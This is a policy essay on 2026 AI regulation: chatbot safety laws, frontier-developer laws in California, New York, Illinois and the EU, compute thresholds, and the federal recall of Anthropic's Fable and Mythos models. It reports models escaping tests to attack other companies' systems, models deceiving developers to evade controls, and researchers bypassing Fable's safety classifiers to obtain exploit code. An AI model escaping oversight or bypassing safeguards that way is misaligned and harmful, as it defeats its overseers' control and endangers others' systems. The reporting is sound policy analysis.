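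The lawsuits then shaped the bills. By the spring of 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 cases, most of them brought by parents of children who had died by suicide or attempted it. The lawsuits repeatedly claimed that companies had designed chatbots to make users emotionally dependent and that safety features were missing or unreliable. Bills in Washington, Oregon, Iowa and Georgia directly addressed the first complaint. Kentucky also sued Character.AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* quotes a lawyer who called a letter on chatbots from more than 40 states a "seminal" moment.

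The lawsuits can't show how common the harm is. Families sue only if they find the conversations, connect them with the death and can face a court case, so 13 probably undercounts the families who blame a chatbot. But a transcript shows only what the chatbot wrote, not whether the child would have lived without it, and some troubled teenagers may have turned to a chatbot because they were already in danger. Chatbots may also have helped some teenagers, and those cases produce no lawsuits.

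California's annual reports will help a little by showing how often companies referred users to crisis services, though a high number could mean either many users in distress or a sensitive detector. To estimate the risk, regulators would still need to compare similar teenagers who do and don't use chatbots.

### Whether these laws follow risk

Supporters of the laws have a good argument that risk alone explains them. Children have died, and court documents record what the chatbots told them. The duties also roughly match the danger. They are strictest for minors and for conversations about suicide, and they mostly do not apply to customer service bots. The argument that companies should refer suicidal children to a crisis line does not depend on forecasts about superintelligence.

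Both parties seem to have found this convincing. Of the states that enacted such laws in 2026, Brennen counts six under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. The burden is also modest, since showing a reminder every three hours costs a large company almost nothing. Even a small reduction in deaths would make the rule look good in a table like Morrall's. The age checks that some bills require cost more and reduce users' privacy.

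The argument is less convincing as a reason to regulate chatbots before other kinds of AI. Harms are documented partly because they are easy to see, and legislators cannot compare them with harms that leave no transcript. An unfair hiring program could wrongly reject thousands of people without any of them knowing. The chatbot laws could be explained by either legibility or risk, because chatbots are visible and have plausibly contributed to deaths. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing chatbots that are equally risky but fall on different sides of a legal boundary.

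### Chatbots inside other products

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared early 2026 bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, all structured much like Oregon's law. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Transformer concluded that the exemption could free companies such as Google and Meta from the rules for their popular chatbots.

A teenager might have the same conversation with a chatbot in its own app and with one inside a messaging app or search page, but under the exemption only the company with the standalone app would have to refer the teenager to a crisis line. This difference is hard to justify by risk, because a chatbot built into a service that teenagers already use may reach more of them, including some who never went looking for a companion.

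Legibility doesn't explain the exemption either, since embedded chatbots are among the easiest to find. Industry influence is a more likely explanation. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists supply whole bills and then use other groups to create an impression of local support.

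The evidence that Google wrote the exemption is circumstantial. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. Legislators often copy one another, which could also explain the similar wording in several states. Even so, five of the six bills departed from Oregon's law in the same direction, one that suited Google, which supported three of them.

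The bills also limited who could enforce them. In the strictest versions, only the state attorney general could act, so parents like Sewell Setzer's could not have sued under the new law. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which favours stronger rules, warned that some attorneys general lack the staff and money for enforcement. Businesses argue that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims.

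Another limit is that companies often cannot tell which users are children. Hawaii's bill applied the extra duties only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's only if the minor held an account. A 13-year-old using a free chatbot without signing in might therefore get no protection. Jaisimha called this a loophole. Bagchi worried that Hawaii's bill would instead lead companies to check everyone's age or collect more data about them, and he argued that nobody can verify age without invading privacy. Both identified a real difficulty, because the extra duties depend on whether a user is a minor, which companies often cannot learn without collecting more information about everyone.

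The governors of Colorado, Hawaii, Georgia and Idaho signed their states' bills, according to Gluck and Fryc, while Arizona's governor vetoed hers and Nebraska enacted a different bill. Legislators were still changing the texts after Transformer's report in March, when one person close to the talks in Colorado said that amendments might remove the exemption, so the March drafts don't show which chatbots the final laws exempt. Georgia's law does cover chatbots inside other products.

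## Laws on frontier AI developers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

State legislators regulated visible chatbots, as predicted. The prediction that frontier model development would escape regulation has not held up, because by late 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all enacted laws for frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws together as "essentially a national framework". However, the laws require developers to provide far less than the maker of a new drug must, and they may not cover some of the riskiest models.

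### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers a company once it starts training a model above a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any fine-tuning the developer does later counts towards that threshold. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to these developers.

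The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself is outside this definition, which is why California needed a separate law for chatbots.

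A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including internal deployment and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

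The duty on internal deployment is evidence against the legibility explanation. Legislators wrote it within three years of ChatGPT's release, even though outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses its own unreleased model and no older law had a category for such use.

When releasing a model, frontier developers of any size must also publish a report with basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

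A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The act also protects employees who manage these risks. If such an employee reports a serious danger and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The legislature acknowledged in the act (text in the legal database AGORA) that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. Their main new burden is that the state can now fine them for breaking commitments that used to be voluntary. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies found the same pattern across the states up to June 2026. The strictest bills failed, and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

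### What California can learn from the reports

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the governor under the motto "trust but verify". According to Ziosi and her co-authors, AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later. This resembles the swap reporting that Congress required in 2010, except that California required the evidence before a disaster.

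SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

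The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In an article published with *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that three of the four kinds of incident count only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign government copied the weights of a company's strongest model, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI doubts that a developer could judge this with confidence. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

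For incidents that qualify, the developer provides the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal deployment, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't allow the Office of Emergency Services to order a technical investigation. The summaries on internal deployment have a similar weakness, because they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company that studies its risks less has less to report.

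California may soon fix part of this. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company's systems, an executive order directed state officials to recommend a broader definition of incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's law much more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI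 Developers* (2026).

New York still differs from California in giving oversight to a regulator with continuing powers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, and it will register covered developers and charge them fees to fund its work, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a deadline that was among the most disputed points in the negotiations.

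Illinois went furthest in checking what companies report. Its law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 to assess their compliance. California and New York have no such requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. MeriTalk reports that companies must have a published framework by then, whereas Wilson Sonsini (2026) appears to place that duty in the later phase with the audits.

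The table compares the main terms. Under the state laws, the revenue line decides who has the most demanding duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, but developers can contest |
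| Revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Trigger | Training, internal deployment, release | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Putting the model on the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
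| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general | European Commission |

New York's maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million and 0.006% for one with $50 billion. The EU's maximum for the larger company is $1.5 billion, 500 times as much. Penalties in all three states are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the state laws will probably work mainly through publicity and through customers and insurers who read the published documents. None of the three state laws lets members of the public sue over a broken safety duty.

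John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Screening depends on the opposite assumption, since an agency would need to know what makes a model safe enough to approve. Legislators in all three states decided that nobody could yet write such a standard.

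### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 began as a law about AI systems built for a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to LawAI. This suggests that the prediction separated consumer products from frontier development too sharply, since a popular consumer product led lawmakers to regulate the model behind it.

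The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models as capable as the most advanced ones. The act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Providers of models in the class must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act limits those risks to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

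The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring. So in Europe, frontier model developers came under enforceable rules before the sellers of many ordinary AI products, which is the opposite of what the prediction implied.

The act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", but a definition written for AI systems limits this newer duty. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI, "property" here seems to mean physical objects. If a model broke into a company's servers without causing physical damage, its provider would therefore not clearly have to report it. The Commission has tried to close this gap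 with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

It is harder to determine when the EU AI Act begins to apply. The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some scholars argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. This reading would bring much of the training process under the act. It would do little to cover a model that its developer never intends to sell, and LawAI considers the act's application to such models uncertain.

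### One company under four laws

Suppose a start-up has raised several billion dollars but earned only $40 million last year, and no large company controls it. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, above every threshold in the table. Its engineers use the model to write software and to help design its successor, and nobody outside the company can use it.

In California the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to write a framework or send the state a summary of the risks of internal deployment. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model either, because the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and lending the model to outside testers doesn't count. It must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish whistleblowers.

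But if the start-up fails to report an incident, the act provides no penalty, because its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The attorney general would have to use another law. Employees who suffer retaliation, however, can sue the start-up whatever its size.

New York's law is unlikely to add anything when it takes effect. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* describes how the law uses California's definitions and how the attorney general and the new office have powers against large frontier developers. Any duty New York places on smaller developers may be as hard to enforce as California's. Illinois's framework and audit requirements also apply to large developers, so the start-up would not need an auditor.

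The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold, and the start-up's model used 30 times the training compute at which the act presumes systemic risk. But the start-up has put nothing on the European market, so it probably has no duties unless courts read the act more broadly than its wording suggests.

The next table shows what happens if one fact about the start-up changes. The model is the same in all three columns.

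| | Revenue $40 million, internal use only | Revenue $600 million, internal use only | Revenue $40 million, released worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and whistleblower rules, no penalty for missed reports | Also a framework, summaries on internal deployment and penalties | As in the first column, plus a basic report on the model |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably nothing enforceable | Registration, fees, 72-hour incident reports and penalties | Probably nothing enforceable |
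| Illinois, from 2027 | Probably nothing enforceable | 72-hour incident reports and a framework covering internal use, audits from 2028 | Probably nothing enforceable |
| European Union | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | All duties for models with systemic risk |

The differences in obligations come from what triggers each law. The trigger in the American states is mostly the developer's size, and in the EU it is whether the developer has put a model on the market there. A developer's revenue doesn't affect a thief's interest in its model's weights, and a model that escapes its developer's control is equally dangerous whether or not it is on the EU market.

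The revenue threshold has sensible reasons behind it. A university or small firm might not be able to cope with the paperwork, and the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The start-up, however, is at the frontier. Small companies there are unusual because training at this scale is very expensive, but investors do fund AI laboratories before they have much to sell. The legislature recognised that smaller companies might come to pose a catastrophic risk and left them to a future law.

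### Why lawmakers measure training compute

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for risk because more compute has usually produced more capable models, and because it can be measured. In its comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI wrote that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that compute best meets these criteria for now.

Computing thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate before training whether the law will cover its model. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 12 days and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 116 days. Whoever rents out the chips could also make a good estimate from their number, their speed and the time. Officials can't do the same for a model's ability to help make a weapon,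 which they could learn only by testing the finished product.

The 10^26 threshold had little technical basis, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced it when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, a category meant for a few exceptional models will soon include many ordinary ones.

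The same number also misses dangerous models, for three reasons.

First, training becomes more efficient. Suppose training a model to a certain level of ability takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today, and better methods halve that by next year. A developer that then trains an equally capable model uses 8 × 10^25 operations, and the model does not legally count as a frontier model.

Developers can also use distillation, training a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 5 × 10^24, the student is at one-twentieth of the American threshold, though it may have much of the teacher's ability. New York's original bill addressed this gap by covering distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments replaced that provision with California's language to make the state laws uniform.

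Newer reasoning models weaken the measure in another way, because they do much of their computing when they answer a question, and this computing, called inference, does not count towards the threshold. A developer could use a hundred times more computing on each hard question and get better answers without changing the model's training total, and so without changing its legal status.

A threshold may also change what people build. Like the French householders who built fewer windows, an AI developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. This would be easy, because the developer controls the run and can track the total.

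The EU's version handles these problems better. It uses compute only to decide which models to look at first, then lets a developer argue that its model isn't among the most capable. The American scientists who defended genetic engineering as a trigger for review likewise argued that it only selected what to examine first. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes in its yearly review, and the legislature has to enact them.

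The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous abilities. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) likewise considers compute workable for now but wants the definition to move towards capabilities. However, under a capability-based definition, a developer would not know whether the law covered its model until it had trained and tested it, and would have a reason to test badly. A threshold based on computing operations can be a poor measure of danger, but a company can't avoid it by testing less carefully.

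### Regulating the company instead

Some critics of compute thresholds would regulate any company that meets a criterion, such as spending more than a certain amount on AI research. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, the law covers all of the company's relevant work, whatever the size of each model.

The case for regulating developers rather than individual models is strongest where the danger doesn't belong to one model. Weak security threatens everything a company stores. The same engineers and managers produce distilled models, unfinished models and internal tools, but lawmakers who regulate individual models have to decide separately whether to cover each. Rules for developers can also use a company's spending to determine whom they cover. Spending already appears in audited accounts, and it remains a meaningful measure when training methods change.

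LawAI recommends a limited version of this approach for California, in which the duty to report incidents would belong to the developer and cover all its general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. LawAI recommends this because it is unclear whether the act covered the internal model mainly responsible for OpenAI's July incident. Public information doesn't settle whether that model had passed 10^26 operations. LawAI also wants the list of reportable incidents to consist of events that people can observe, such as a theft of weights or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

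In its earlier comments on the draft California report, LawAI nevertheless preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Spending and revenue are also proxies for risk. A large advertising company may spend billions on harmless AI, and a small team may develop a dangerous capability with little money. The start-up with $40 million in revenue escapes most of SB 53 because of a revenue threshold applied to the company, but a rule based on research spending would cover it. The choice of measure therefore matters more than whether lawmakers apply it to the model or to its developer.

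The state laws already mix the two approaches, using compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify companies that can afford to comply. This combination is easy to administer, but a developer that falls below either threshold escapes most duties. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by covering any company that meets one of several tests, though this would also cover more harmless firms.

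### Registers of developers

To apply any of these laws, a regulator needs to know which companies to watch. SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so California learns about a company when it publishes a framework, reports an incident or appears in the news. The FDA had the same trouble with laboratories' own tests, because it had never asked for a list of them.

New York's law is the first of these state laws to create a register of developers. Registration is a light burden because the developer identifies itself and pays a fee, but doesn't need permission to train or sell anything. The register lets the state question every covered developer at once and notice when one stops reporting. Supporters of a wider register argue that governments should build this knowledge before deciding on stricter rules, which is close to the reasoning behind SB 53.

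Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a government could check the register against the customers of chip makers and data centres. The objection from the Reedley warehouse, that people with something to hide won't register, therefore applies only in part.

The more serious weakness is that a register contains only the kinds of companies the law has already defined. New York's will list large frontier developers, but not the start-up in the example. A register meant to find unexpected dangers would need a much lower threshold than the one for the duties that follow from it. A law could require a name and address from anyone who trains a model above 10^25 operations, and a framework from only some of them.

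### Regulating the uses of AI

Other critics think that rules on models miss much of the danger. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing the risks in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't do it alone. A hospital, a bank and a power company use the same model in different ways, and each already has a regulator that knows the business. Writers at the Foundation for American Innovation argue that the model may stop being the right thing to regulate, because controls on it neglect how customers later adapt and use it.

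This argument is persuasive for harms that depend on how a model is used, such as discrimination in hiring, because the developer of a general model can't foresee each employer's mistakes. The Center for Data Innovation notes that rules on hiring discrimination already apply to the people using a system.

That argument is much less persuasive for the harms that SB 53 lists. Someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon is not in an industry with a regulator, and someone who steals the weights will not follow rules on responsible use. Internal deployment has no outside user. If the start-up's model damages its own controls while helping to design the next model, a health or banking regulator has no reason to know the model exists.

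## Anthropic's Mythos: federal control of frontier models through export law

State laws mostly require frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents, but in June 2026 the federal government made a company withdraw two models three days after releasing them. Congress had passed no AI law that allowed this. Officials used export rules, although foreign customers only sent the models questions over the internet and received answers.

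### A voluntary review

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it would not put the model on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. No law required Anthropic to restrict access. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them.

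President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and compulsory the scheme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

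Federal controls depend on what a model can do, whereas state laws use training compute. The federal controls could therefore cover a small model that had learned to hack by imitating a larger one. But hacking is the only ability that counts, so they would not cover a model that was mediocre at breaking into computers, even if it could help someone make a dangerous biological virus.

Developers do not have to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden found no penalty for staying out, but warned that companies that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: major developers might decline, the definition might be too narrow, and the review might be too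 short to find the risks.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, went on general sale. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

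On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it switched both models off for everyone.

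The government acted because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. As with the petunias and the Reedley warehouse, officials learned of the problem from an outsider, even though they had reviewed this model.

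The two sides disagree about how serious the discovery was. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

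Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can easily repeat the test. If the result is right, Amazon's researchers had not extracted anything that only Fable could provide.

That does not fully answer the government's worry. Fable was Mythos behind a filter, so any bypass of the filter might matter more than the first output someone got with it. Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass unblocks a single behaviour while a universal one unblocks a whole class, and that nobody had found a universal one in Fable. The company admits that someone probably will eventually, and that no developer can prevent every bypass. If the government treated each narrow bypass as a reason for recall, it wrote, hardly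 any new model could stay on sale.

### How an export rule reaches a model used at home

The Export Administration Regulations cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a model's weights are controlled, a company may therefore need a licence to let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco open the file containing them.

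The Commerce Department can impose such a requirement on a single company with an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that takes effect immediately and without public comment. The department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The legal difficulty is that a customer who types a question into Fable never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this counts as releasing technology:

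- Commerce decided in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.
- The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original.
- The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

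Commerce has some possible answers. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits Mythos better. It could argue that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can distil a model by asking it huge numbers of questions, a practice Anthropic has complained about. Or it could argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some of a model's outputs are controlled technology because they contain the information needed for a cyberattack. But that would justify controlling only those outputs, and the letter covered the models as a whole.

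Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible but far from clear. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such use. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them.

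### What the export rule misses

Export law does not cover training a model, because training releases nothing to anyone. The letter did restrict internal deployment, but only according to the nationality of the staff. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not use Mythos to help design its successor, but an American engineer could. The restriction did not apply to copies of the model running experiments on their own, because a model has no nationality.

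Nationality is thus a poor proxy for misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check customers' nationality, it could legally have kept selling Fable to Americans, including criminals. Rozenshtein pointed out that the rule might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers that they could be making deemed exports themselves if their foreign employees used a controlled model, or if automated systems sent it requests on those employees' behalf.

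Many developers, including leading Chinese ones, release their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Export controls have so far also left these open-weight models alone because nobody can practically contain them, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Officials could enforce the June letter only because Anthropic kept the model on computers it controlled.

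### Why officials used an old power

No newer power was available, because the review scheme was not due until August and Congress had given no agency authority to block a model. The Biden administration had written a rule adding the weights of advanced models to the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Officials who wanted to act within days therefore had to find an existing law that covered something about Fable, much as the FDA used Theranos's blood tube to regulate the company.

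The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the letter a stark contradiction of the executive order, which had disclaimed licensing ten days earlier. The letter did contradict the order politically, but the two are legally compatible. According to the text in the Federal Register, the order's disclaimer covers only what its section on frontier models authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including any to require licences.

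Two days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a different kind of law, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted mandatory tests by a qualified third party, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research by AI systems that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block models that failed. The June letter used the blocking power he had proposed, but without the tests.

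### How access returned, and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

Anthropic negotiated with the government for two weeks. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls.

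The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so part of the settlement's burden fell on the public, who got a slightly less useful product.

OpenAI had meanwhile received a request instead of an order. On 25 June, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked it to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A person familiar with the matter said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" ability.

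The limited launch came the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder wording, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests, the model could find flaws in two web browsers but could not carry out a complete attack on them unaided. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

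It's hard to say how voluntary this arrangement was. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the letter to Anthropic, so the letter cannot explain all of it. But by 25 June every developer knew what had happened to Anthropic, which, by the government's account, had refused a request.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told CBS News on 3 August that the review scheme was complete, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

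It makes sense to keep a test of hacking ability secret, because publishing it would show attackers which skills the government worries about most. That reasoning does not apply to the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also notes that there are no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria.

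### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Export law was the second existing power the government used against Anthropic in 2026. In February the Pentagon had begun treating the company as a "supply-chain risk", which stopped the military and its partners from using its products. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

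The courts have disagreed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

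This power depends on a company's position as a supplier, much like the conditions on federal research money, and has little to do with how dangerous a model is to the public. In February the government objected to limits Anthropic wanted to place on the use of its models, and in June it objected that the limits on Fable were too weak. Both complaints could be sincere, since a general may want a tool without restrictions while a cybersecurity official wants strict ones for everyone else. But a developer would learn very little from the two actions about what the government wants.

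### Models that reached outside systems during tests

Export law also did nothing about a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, when unreleased models under test broke into other organisations' systems. The best known was OpenAI's in July. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings they received months earlier.

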